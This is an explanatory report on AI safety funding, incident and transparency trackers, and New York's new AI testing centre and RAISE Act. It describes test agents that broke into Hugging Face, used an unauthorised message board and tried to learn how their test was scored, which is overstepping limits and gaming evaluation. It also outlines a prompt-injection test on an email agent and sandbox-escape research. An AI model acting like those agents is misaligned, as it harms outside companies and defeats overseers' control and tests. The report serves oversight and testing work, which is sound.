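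The EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* reports that, by June 2022, CHAI had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied about 95 per cent of the three funders' combined total.

That is probably too high as a share of all support for CHAI's work, because the forum belongs to the effective altruism movement and lists only donors close to it. In 2016 Russell also had about $2.1 million for himself and his students from the Future of Life Institute, the US defence research agency DARPA and Britain's Leverhulme Trust. Including that money lowers Open Philanthropy's share to about 85 per cent. Professors' university salaries and students' government fellowships would lower it further, but no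 published figure covers them.

CHAI depends on the funder but accounts for a very small part of its giving. Longterm Wiki reports that the funder gave away more than $1 billion in 2025. The renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, compared with the roughly $7 million that Russell once estimated a fully funded centre could spend. The renewal's five years, counted from the award date, ended in January 2026, and it is unclear whether the funder has renewed it again. CHAI was still advertising for a research scientist in February 2026.

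### The objection to donor influence

A donor with this large a share could influence which dangers academics study. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) make a broader version of this argument in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Its members recruit through online forums and career advice, publish forecasts and research papers, and run prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. Donors have put large sums into the community's organisations, including academic research groups. As its members take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas gain influence over how other people think about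 AI.

Two 2026 papers develop the criticism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on Ahmed and colleagues for the risk of a monoculture, in which a small group relies on trust and reputation and has an outsized effect on policy. *Whose Safety?*, which is about the neglect of anti-Black harm, adds a mechanism that works without instructions from donors. Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that determine which tests people build, and those tests affect which research gets funded and published.

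Funder influence is also a concern at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened in 2019 to advise policymakers on security and new technology. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million, roughly ten times CHAI's launch grant. The funder's priorities deserve closer attention at a policy centre, because its briefings can reach officials who have no time to look for a second opinion, whereas a biased paper on the off-switch game would face scrutiny from other computer scientists before it affected anyone.

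Open Philanthropy said openly that it funded the Berkeley centre to build the field of AI safety. It expected the centre to draw in more researchers and establish the subject within machine learning. It also wrote that Russell seemed more focused on "the specific risks we are most focused on" than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. The funder chose him for views he already held, so it did not need to change his mind. This makes crude interference less likely, but it doesn't answer Ahmed and colleagues, because a professor with different worries would have had to find the money for a centre elsewhere.

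The funder's best defence is that in 2016 it knew of no other likely source of substantial money in the near future, and Russell did not plan to announce a centre without it. He had applied for a government grant, but it was very competitive and the decision was still months away. Money from elsewhere might not have been neutral either. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced the journal issue that included the paper by Ahmed and colleagues. They argued that a small group of industrialists already constrains what mainstream computer science publications can say.

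Open Philanthropy, the centre's main funder, also gave money to people outside the field. Catherine, who worked on its technical AI grants, wrote that most of the doctoral students in its AI fellowship were not AI safety researchers. But Open Philanthropy said the fellowship was meant partly to foster a community with a shared culture, which is close to what Ahmed and colleagues describe. Gleave, then a student at CHAI, was a 2022 fellow, so the funder was also directly supporting at least one of the centre's students.

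*Epistemic Norms* proposes requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. Outsiders could then check claims that now depend on reputation, which would help expose bad research. This remedy would leave the donors in place, so it would do less to get unfunded questions studied.

### Did the money change the agenda?

The research topics CHAI proposed in 2016 were mostly about human values: how a machine could infer them from text and video, how to handle vague terms such as "health", and how to make trade-offs between people. By 2023 the centre was also working on recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media, which according to Russell's report were "already causing preventable harms". One of its scientists, Jonathan Stray, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court on the subject. Another group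 found a simple way to beat Go programs that play better than any human, using a strategy that would not fool a person.

Ahmed and colleagues, as quoted in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), say that people in the field are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events". Much of CHAI's recommender research does not fit that description, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Open Philanthropy confined the centre to distant catastrophes. CHAI's faculty also includes Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and healthcare. But her presence is little evidence of the effect of Open Philanthropy's money unless that money pays for her work, and CHAI does not publish a breakdown by project.

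A funder's influence is easier to see when it chooses the research topics. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million for work in areas chosen by Open Philanthropy and its technical advisers. Open Philanthropy invited people who had barely thought about these topics to apply, and said it had seen many researchers switch into safety in recent years. If so, philanthropic money has probably changed what some academics study, as the funder intended. Whether that is a distortion depends on how important their previous subjects were and on whether the funder is right about the risks.

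## What tracking units record: projects at MIT and Stanford

CHAI's researchers mostly study how future AI systems should work, while tracking projects document existing ones. These projects use public or volunteered information, so they do not need a testing centre's access to unreleased models or a university's authority to monitor AI use on campus.

Projects at MIT and Stanford, and an index of AI agents led by researchers at Cambridge, cover these subjects:

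| Subject | Project | Source of data | Updates | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risks | AI Risk Repository (MIT) | Published lists of AI risks | Four versions, August 2024 to December 2025 | Companies, auditors, governments |
| Incidents | AI Incident Tracker (MIT) | Reports that people submit to a public database | As the database grows | Policymakers, risk managers |
| Safeguards | AI Risk Mitigation Map (MIT) | Published guidance and frameworks | Irregular | Companies that write AI controls |
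| Model capabilities | AI Index (Stanford) | Test results and other published data | Yearly | Policymakers, executives, journalists |
| Developers' disclosures | Foundation Model Transparency Index (Stanford and others) | Company reports and public documents | October 2023, May 2024, December 2025 | Legislators, business customers, investors |
| Deployed agents | AI Agent Index (Cambridge, MIT and others) | Public documents and letters to developers | 2024 and 2025 editions | Researchers, policymakers |

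The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the group behind MIT's three projects, says on its *About Us* page that its website has had more than 370,000 users. Credo AI, a company that helps others manage AI risk, based its list of controls partly on the group's catalogues of risks and safeguards. A safeguard's inclusion does not mean it is effective, and the initiative asks chatbots that draw on its data to make that distinction.

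Stanford's AI Index, from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), has the widest range. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) has nine chapters, covering subjects from technical performance to public opinion. The staff mainly collect other people's measurements, which lets them cover many subjects but also means they pass on errors in the originals. For example, The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) highlights a rise in scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, from 60 to nearly 100 per cent in one year. OpenAI had reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of these problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A near-perfect score may therefore partly reflect memory.

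The AI Index also republishes other trackers' results. Its incident figures come from the AI Incident Database, and its company transparency figures come from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) summarises both sets of figures from the AI Index, so the same number appearing in two of these sources is still a single measurement.

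### MIT's catalogue of predicted risks

The AI Risk Repository collects risks that other people have described, whether or not they have happened. Its team reads published frameworks, such as government papers, academic surveys and company reports, and enters each risk they list in a database. The frameworks are hard to combine. One may include the risk that humans create dangerous AI by mistake, while another lists noisy training data, and neither item is clearly a subcategory of the other. The team therefore classifies every entry in two ways.

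The causal classification has three parts:

- **Entity:** whether a human, an AI system or something else causes the harm.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is intentional, meaning an expected result of pursuing some goal, or unintentional.
- **Timing:** whether it occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" option for unclear cases. The domain classification sorts risks by subject, from discrimination to failures of AI systems. It now has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

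The current total of risks in the repository is uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), which announced version 4, gives over 1,700 risks in one place and over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks in another. The lower figure is probably left over from version 3, because the first three versions together added about 1,670 risks from 65 frameworks. Version 4 added about 200 risks from nine more frameworks, which would make 74 frameworks. Neither total measures how dangerous AI is, because a risk that ten frameworks mention can produce ten entries.

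### How MIT codes incidents

The AI Incident Tracker covers reported events. Members of the public and experts submit reports, often news articles, to the AI Incident Database. The Responsible AI Collaborative, the non-profit that runs the database, reviews each report. Software from the company Arcola AI then uses a large language model to classify each incident for MIT. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covered 1,600 incidents by November 2026, a figure that is similar to the repository's count of risks only by coincidence.

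People had tried to classify the incidents by hand. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 were classified under a scheme from CSET, the Georgetown policy centre. Another scheme covered what a system was for, how it worked and what technical fault made it fail. Software made it practical to classify the whole database, but a person checked only some of the results.

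The software applies MIT's causal and domain classifications, assigns a risk level from the European Union's AI Act, and rates the severity of 13 categories of harm. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* explains that the severity scale was needed because MIT's domains describe types of risk. Without it, a legislator could find every incident that involved misinformation but not every incident in which someone died or lost money.

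There is limited evidence that the software classifies incidents correctly. According to the tracker's main page, the team has spot-checked the results but not finished a systematic validation study. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline* goes further, reporting that the software agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and that an article on this is planned. Two experts may not agree very often, so outsiders cannot judge how reassuring this is until the team publishes the article.

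Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up a growing share of reported incidents from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving incapable or unreliable systems fell. Tools that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the total. An earlier summary, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentional and 2 per cent as occurring before deployment.

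### Coding the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

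*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes what the agents did. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the test's scoring software worked, not to steal the answers.

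An illustrative coding, not MIT's own, might look like this:

| Field | Plausible code | Reason to choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | Human, because OpenAI's staff set up the test and did not contain the agents |
| Intent | Intentional | Unintentional, because OpenAI did not want the agents to attack anyone |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | Post-deployment, if the agents ran on a released model or if any action on an outside company's systems counts |
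| Domain | AI system safety: goals in conflict with human ones | Malicious use: cyberattacks; or AI system safety: risks from many interacting agents |
| Severity | Lowest rating for physical harm | Ratings for financial and data losses depend on what Hugging Face discloses |

The choice of entity largely determines the code for intent. If a coder decides that the AI caused the breach, the breach is intentional, because access to Hugging Face was an expected result of what the agents were trying to do, whether or not they were conscious or malicious. If the coder blames OpenAI's staff instead, the breach is an accident. Two careful coders who disagree about responsibility could therefore disagree on both fields.

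The breach is hard to classify by timing because MIT's categories are based on the assumption that a system does little in the outside world before deployment. The breach happened during a test, but its victim was a real company. The pre-deployment category has so few incidents that coding a handful of similar cases one way or the other would noticeably change its share.

The domain a coder chooses depends on how they interpret METR's account of the agents' aim. The agents tried to find out how the test would score them, which OpenAI had not authorised, so their behaviour conflicted with what people wanted. But another coder could argue that OpenAI had given the agents the goal of doing well on the test, and they pursued it by forbidden means. That coder might prefer the cyberattack category, even though it belongs to a domain for malicious actors and no person had ordered the attack.

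A breach involving 700 agents would normally count as one incident, however coders classify it, and so would a single fake video of a politician. Readers need the severity ratings to tell whether incidents are becoming more serious, but these are the hardest part to complete while the victim is still working out its losses.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what AI companies disclose about their main models. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index does not measure whether a model is safe, so a company can score well by openly describing a dangerous model.

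*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the index, which has 100 indicators in three groups. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. One indicator requires a developer to measure and disclose how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to assess the model. A large overlap would let the model do well by recalling answers. None of the 13 companies disclosed this overlap adequately.

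The team has changed its method with each edition:

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for the other six | 40.69 | 95 |

For the first edition, the team collected public documents, scored them and gave companies a chance to dispute the results. For the second, it asked companies to write their own reports and discussed the reports with company staff for several months. Companies could add information they had never published, and each did so for 16.6 indicators on average, which explains much of the 21-point rise. The rise was still an improvement because the information became public, but a company could raise its score by reporting more thoroughly.

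*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), co-hosted by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 per cent in 2024. The index team wrote reports for six other companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for documents the team had missed. Staff checked everything the agent found.

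The average then fell by 17 points, partly for reasons that have little to do with companies becoming more secretive. Four of the 13 companies were new and scored between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49. The team also replaced many indicators and made others stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) asks readers to keep the changed criteria in mind, but its headline doesn't mention them.

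Declining to cooperate also affects a company's score. Mistral scored 55 in 2024, when it wrote its own report, and 18 in 2025, when the team had to write one. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports generally scored much higher. The scores alone don't show how much of Mistral's fall came from withholding information and how much from declining to help.

Changes in particular companies' conduct are better evidence of a real decline. Meta, which fell from 60 points to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. These direct comparisons of what a company published do not depend on how the team calculates an average.

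IBM, by contrast, scored 95, the highest in the index's history. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce it. This makes it harder for the other companies to argue that such disclosure is impossible, though IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

### The AI Agent Index

AI agents can carry out tasks with limited supervision, such as booking travel through a web browser. Many agent developers use another company's model. That company may have tested the model thoroughly, but its tests do not necessarily cover what happens when an agent can spend money or send emails.

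The *2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 prominent agents. Only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. The index has 240 fields for safety information across the 30 agents, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of them, or 56 per cent. Developers shared far more about what their products could do.

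An empty field means that the researchers found no public information; the developer may still have done safety work. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts the response rate at 23 per cent, with substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Companies that had done unpublished tests could therefore have mentioned them, but most did not.

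### Limits of the data

Journalists notice some kinds of incident more easily than others. A fake video of a celebrity attracts attention quickly, but someone refused a loan by a faulty system may never learn that AI was involved. Incidents involving generated images, voices and video make up a large share of those recorded, perhaps partly because they are easy to recognise and report.

Incident counts also depend heavily on definitions. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in all of 2025, according to Help Net Security, while a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. Both counts have been rising, but comparing a figure from one with a later figure from the other would be meaningless. Changes within a project can cause the same problem. The AI Agent Index substantially revised its criteria and fields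 between its two editions, so differences between them do not necessarily reflect changes in agents.

The counts also don't account for how much people use AI. The AI Incident Database's total rose by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025, from 233 to 362. If use doubled, incidents per use fell by about 22 per cent. If use rose by only a quarter, the rate increased by about 24 per cent. Airlines report flights as well as crashes, so people can calculate the risk of flying, but nobody publishes an equivalent figure for AI.

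Companies hold much of the missing information. Wan and colleagues found that the subjects companies were least open about included usage data, training data, computing power and their models' effects on society. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), finds that criminal uses of AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

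MIT's team asks users to treat trends in its incident data as indicative and confirm them by other means. Stanford's transparency index questions whether market pressure will lead companies to disclose more about the topics they are most secretive about, and suggests that governments consider requiring disclosure. California and the European Union have already passed laws on transparency about the risks of frontier models. Such laws could help most in estimating incident rates if they covered usage, because better classification of news reports cannot show how often AI works without incident.

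### Who maintains the projects

The MIT AI Risk Initiative is part of MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the technology and economics of computing. The initiative works closely with the University of Queensland in Australia. Its core team has eight members, including one software engineer. Students, fellows and outside collaborators do some of the work, and they tend not to stay long. The initiative's *Team* page listed 17 collaborators in March 2026, and by November 11 of them were alumni and one had joined the core team. Short stays are normal for students, but with each departure the team loses someone who knew how it had resolved difficult cases.

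Open Philanthropy, CHAI's main funder, awarded MIT $13,277,348 over four years for research on AI's trends and impacts led by Neil Thompson, FutureTech's director. Open Philanthropy's *Massachusetts Institute of Technology* dates the award to 2022 and lists a further $2,911,324 in 2023. If the four years began promptly, they end in 2026. The description of the larger award does not mention the AI Risk Initiative, which had not released its repository by then, so it is unclear how much of the money reached the initiative or what will fund it next.

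The existing data could remain available after a grant ends. MIT publishes most of it under a licence that lets anyone copy and build on it, and the Responsible AI Collaborative holds the original incident reports. But someone would still have to pay for the classification software, add new frameworks and correct mistakes. If this work stopped, visitors might not immediately notice that the database was no longer maintained.

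A yearly index has a more obvious deadline but can still miss it. The second edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out seven months after the first, and the third came out 19 months after the second. The latest edition took the team a year and assessed models that their developers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) was still reporting that edition's results as current in October 2026. The project also competes for staff with the companies it grades. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finalised the scores before he left, and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

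## New York's testing centre at Binghamton University

On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR) to test the most advanced AI models. Binghamton University, a campus of the State University of New York (SUNY), hosts the centre, and more than 80 scientists around the state are to take part. New York State wants to produce its own evidence, whereas the projects at MIT and Stanford depend largely on what companies and journalists publish. The scientists can test any model on the market, but the state's new AI safety law does not require developers to show them a model before releasing it.

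### From a research gift to a testing programme

Governor Hochul first announced the centre on 21 January 2026. Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate who co-founded the financial data company Bloomberg, and other donors gave $30 million, and SUNY was to invest $25 million in capital funds. According to *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation’s First Independent AI Research Center* (Office of Governor Hochul, 2026), the centre would do "foundational technical research" into the safety, security and transparency of AI. Hochul hoped it would give New Yorkers confidence in AI, especially where public bodies use it. Secunda, rather than Hochul, talked about testing, and he wanted independent researchers to measure how advanced models behave in real settings.

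Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* divides the centre's work into four "pillars". Three concern whether AI systems are secure, make decisions people can understand, and follow ethical guidelines. The fourth, "repeatable science", covers standards and shared datasets that help scientists who use AI get results that others can reproduce. This is useful even to a chemist whose AI model is harmless, and it has little to do with testing companies' products.

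By November, Hochul was presenting the centre mainly as a testing programme. She said, "They'll independently test and analyze the world's most powerful AI systems" (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). Her office kept research and training in its plans for the centre and still expected it to explore uses of AI in science.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
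|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Research into safe, transparent and repeatable AI | Independent tests of the most advanced models, plus research |
| Reach | A centre at Binghamton | Scientists at institutions across the state |
| Leaders | A national search | Two interim co-directors |
| Claim to be first | First independent AI research centre at a US public university | First statewide AI research institute |

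Binghamton's own description of the centre has changed less. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* lists the main aims as developing new safety and security technology, recruiting researchers to Binghamton, and forming partnerships around the state's computing project. Testing companies' models is not among them. The governor and the university therefore emphasise different jobs, which need different staff. A university usually recruits professors to do original research, while a testing programme needs engineers to repeat similar tests each time a company releases a model.

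The gift pays for the centre's leaders, researchers and research. The $25 million in capital money, which the university calls "proposed" in its FAQ, is for a building and equipment. The centre's temporary home is an office building on Vestal Parkway that the university bought in December 2025. *New AI Center proposed to be built on parking lot*, an article in the student newspaper Pipe Dream, describes officials' plans for a permanent building opposite the main library, with five floors and 150,000 square feet, to be built in three phases. At that size, $25 million comes to about $167 a square foot, which is probably far too little for a research building, and the university is still asking the state for more. The capital funding also came with an unrelated condition that Binghamton change its branding to match SUNY's more closely.

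### Who the 80 scientists are

The 80 scientists are affiliates, not new employees of the centre. FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that they will stay at their home institutions. It is unclear whether the centre will pay them or how much time they have promised. They would amount to 16 full-time researchers if each gave one day a week, but about two if each gave half a day a month.

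The interim co-directors also have demanding jobs at private universities, and neither works at Binghamton or elsewhere in the public SUNY system. Greg Morrisett is dean and vice provost of Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus in New York City, and Jeannette Wing is Columbia University's executive vice president for research. Both are senior computer scientists who should be able to attract good people and get responses from those they contact.

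In January SUNY and Binghamton said they would immediately begin a national search for leaders and affiliated faculty. Ten months later, the state was still planning a national recruiting effort, in these areas:

- the mathematical foundations and limits of AI
- formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system does what its designers specified
- the behaviour of complex systems that act on their own
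- hardware security and privacy
- how models work and how to align them with intended goals
- AI for scientific research and biosecurity

As of late November, neither Hochul nor Binghamton appears to have named a permanent director or any researcher hired for the centre. The gift could pay perhaps 30 researchers $200,000 a year each for five years, if the centre spent it on nothing else.

The research agenda was also unsettled at the launch. The centre held an invitation-only meeting for researchers, government and industry from 12 to 14 November. Binghamton University's *Fall Summit* advertised it as a chance to lay the groundwork for research collaboration and outside partnerships. Binghamton's headline afterwards, as republished by Targeted News Service, was that the experts had gathered "to sharpen focus for new research center". Consulting experts before hiring staff makes sense, but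 Hochul had announced a testing programme two days before the meeting began, and a programme at that stage is unlikely to produce many test results soon.

### How an outside unit tests a released model

Hochul's office has said what the centre will study but has given little detail about how. Tests of a released model usually follow a similar sequence, whoever runs them. Suppose the centre wants to know whether an AI agent that handles office email will obey instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message.

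1. **Define the failure.** The testers might count a run as a failure if the agent forwards a confidential file to the stranger.
2. **Get the model.** With a closed model, the testers pay to send requests to the developer's computers, as any customer would. With an open-weight model, they download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and run it themselves. They record the date and version, because a developer can change a closed model without notice.
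3. **Build a safe environment.** They create an imitation inbox and files, with no connection to real people's accounts.
4. **Run the test many times.** They vary the hidden instruction and repeat each version, because a model can respond differently to identical requests.
5. **Score the results.** Software can check whether the file left the inbox, and people check a sample of its decisions. The testers also run the agent without the hidden instruction, to see whether it makes the same mistake anyway.
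6. **Report the results.** They tell the developer first, so that it can fix the fault before criminals read about it, and then publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

If the agent forwards the file even once, the testers know that it can happen, but 300 attempts without a failure do not prove that it never will. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 attempts without a failure (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). After 300 clean attempts, the testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for the kinds of attack they tried. If the true rate were 0.5 per cent, an agent that received a million such emails would forward the file about 5,000 times.

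Testers can also lose access to a closed model even after its release. To find out whether a chatbot helps people make weapons, they have to ask it for help with weapons. The company's safeguards may not distinguish them from criminals and could block their accounts. The company can exempt testers it knows, but their access then depends on its goodwill.

### What Empire AI provides

The centre will use computers from Empire AI, a $500 million project that gives New York's universities and research institutes shared computing power. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that about $340 million of this is public money and about $160 million is private. The project's first computers are at the University at Buffalo. Hochul attended a groundbreaking there in November for a permanent site, according to WXXI News' *Ground broken for Empire AI site on UB’s North Campus* (2026).

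These computers will be most useful for testing open-weight models, which the centre can run thousands of times, retrain and examine internally without anyone's permission. A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the testers can use Empire AI to generate attacks, simulate an office and score the answers, but not to run, retrain or examine the model itself.

The centre will also have to share Empire AI's computers with researchers who already use them to model chemical interactions and study how hate speech spreads. At the groundbreaking, Hochul gave lung cancer diagnosis, weather tracking and speech therapy for children as examples of Empire AI's uses. It is unclear how much computing time the centre will get. Secunda, the centre's largest known donor, also chairs the board of Empire AI. Bloomberg is best known for financial data and news, so Secunda's money raises fewer doubts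 about the tests than a gift from a frontier developer would.

### What pre-release access would add

Access can be early, deep or both. A developer might let testers use a finished model a month before its release, but only in the way customers later will. Or it might let them examine the inner workings of a model it released a year ago. Each would tell the centre something different:

| Type of access | What testers could learn |
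|---|---|
| Ordinary use before release | The same faults as later, but in time for the developer to fix them or delay the model |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got around the safeguards |
| Complete records of an agent's actions and written reasoning | How a failure developed, and perhaps whether the model recognised the test |
| The model's weights | Which internal processes lead to a behaviour, and whether training left problems that ordinary tests miss |
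| Models that only the company's staff use | Risks from systems that the public may never see |

Testers most need a version of a chatbot without safeguards when they are checking for dangerous knowledge. If a chatbot refuses 100 questions about a biological weapon, its safeguards worked on those questions, but the testers still can't tell whether it could answer them without safeguards. If it could, one new way around the safeguards could suddenly make it dangerous.

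Morrisett described the centre's research problems in CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. He wants to adapt formal methods to stop agents from "escaping their sandboxes". He also wants to understand new kinds of attack and failure and develop defences against them. Some of these problems depend on pre-release access far more than others.

Sandbox research has the least need for access to companies' latest models. A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that isolates a program from everything outside it. Researchers can try to prove that a sandbox blocks every forbidden action, whatever program is inside, and such a proof would apply even to models that do not exist yet. To check a particular company's sandbox, they would need the sandbox's code, which the company may keep private, but not the company's latest model.

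The proof would cover only what the researchers had thought to specify. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent download software from one approved website, and the agent finds a way to leave messages there for other agents. The agents could then communicate even though the sandbox had followed its rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they also exchanged messages that OpenAI had not authorised. A verified sandbox might have stopped them if OpenAI had specified the right restrictions.

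Finding new kinds of failure depends much more on early access. Testers with a customer's account can find many failures in released products, including ones the developer missed. But a new kind of failure is likely to appear first in the newest models, when only the developer can use them. The Hugging Face breach happened during OpenAI's own tests, so a university team with an ordinary account could not have seen the agents preparing it.

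The centre can do much of the early work on defences using open-weight models. A method that stops an open model from obeying hidden instructions might also work on a closed one, but the centre would need the developer's help to install and test it. The centre could do this testing after the model's release, but doing it before would be safer for customers.

### What developers must disclose

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, will make developers disclose more from 1 January 2027. Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the final version in March 2026. It applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, and defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" developer is one whose revenue, with its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar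 year. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out these main duties:

| Duty | Developers | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic transparency report on a model | All frontier developers | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours, or 24 in some cases |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
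| Give fuller information about a deployment | Large developers | By the time of the deployment |
| Register and file a disclosure statement | Large developers operating in New York | By 1 January 2027 |
| Submit summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Quarterly, under current guidance |

The Act focuses on extreme harm. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. An email agent that leaks one customer's file would fall far short. The centre also plans to study privacy and manipulation,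 so it will need to produce more of its own evidence on those subjects.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will administer the Act. It can write rules and has opened the portal where large developers register. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the appointment of its first full-time employee in September. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* (2026) identifies him as Mark Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer at a compliance technology company, and puts the state's budget for implementing the Act at $10.4 million. Companies that break the law could face civil penalties. On 17 November the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce laws on AI.

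None of the duties in the table requires a developer to give the centre a model, before or after release. A large developer's safety framework has to cover third-party evaluation, but that doesn't entitle the centre to be the evaluator. The Act's exception for qualifying academic research at accredited New York colleges frees researchers who train a very large model of their own from some of the rules for developers, but it doesn't give them a right to examine anyone else's models.

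### The objection that companies control access

Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* sees a "potential hole" in the programme because the centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly. The article adds that the RAISE Act will force companies to disclose more but won't solve the problem for unreleased models.

The centre has no legal power, as the objection says, but the objection understates what testers can do with a released product. If a company says that its agent resists hidden instructions, the centre can test that claim by attacking the agent, and can publish the results even if the company dislikes them. The AI Agent Index found public documents for only a minority of the safety information it looked for, and independent tests could fill some of those gaps.

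Engadget's claim about unreleased models also needs a small correction. The RAISE Act makes large developers submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, some of which may never be released. This will give New York some information about systems that outsiders cannot test. But the developer assesses the risk and writes the summary, so the state would still be taking the company at its word, which Hochul said the centre would let it avoid.

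DIGIT might be able to help. According to FingerLakes1.com, the centre will work with the office at the state's request. Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* reports that the researchers will evaluate safety frameworks as well as AI systems. They could evaluate the frameworks from January without seeing a model, by checking whether a company's promises are specific enough to test and whether its released products are consistent with them. It is less clear whether DIGIT could share developers' confidential submissions with scientists who work at ten or more institutions.

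Hochul does not appear to have answered the objection directly. Her remark that "the stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word" is a good argument for independent tests, but not an explanation of how the testers will get unreleased models. She told reporters that she would propose further AI safety laws within weeks. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a second version of the Act that would let regulators scrutinise how models are developed and require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors. It could also limit the computing power available to AI companies. Auditors with a legal right to inspect a model during its development would have much of the access that the centre now lacks, so the centre would benefit from becoming one of those auditors or working for them.

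Until then, the centre depends on agreements with developers. Binghamton has said it will work with industry, and some companies might welcome a university's approval. The centre could publish the terms of every agreement, including any limits on what its researchers may report, so that readers can judge its independence.

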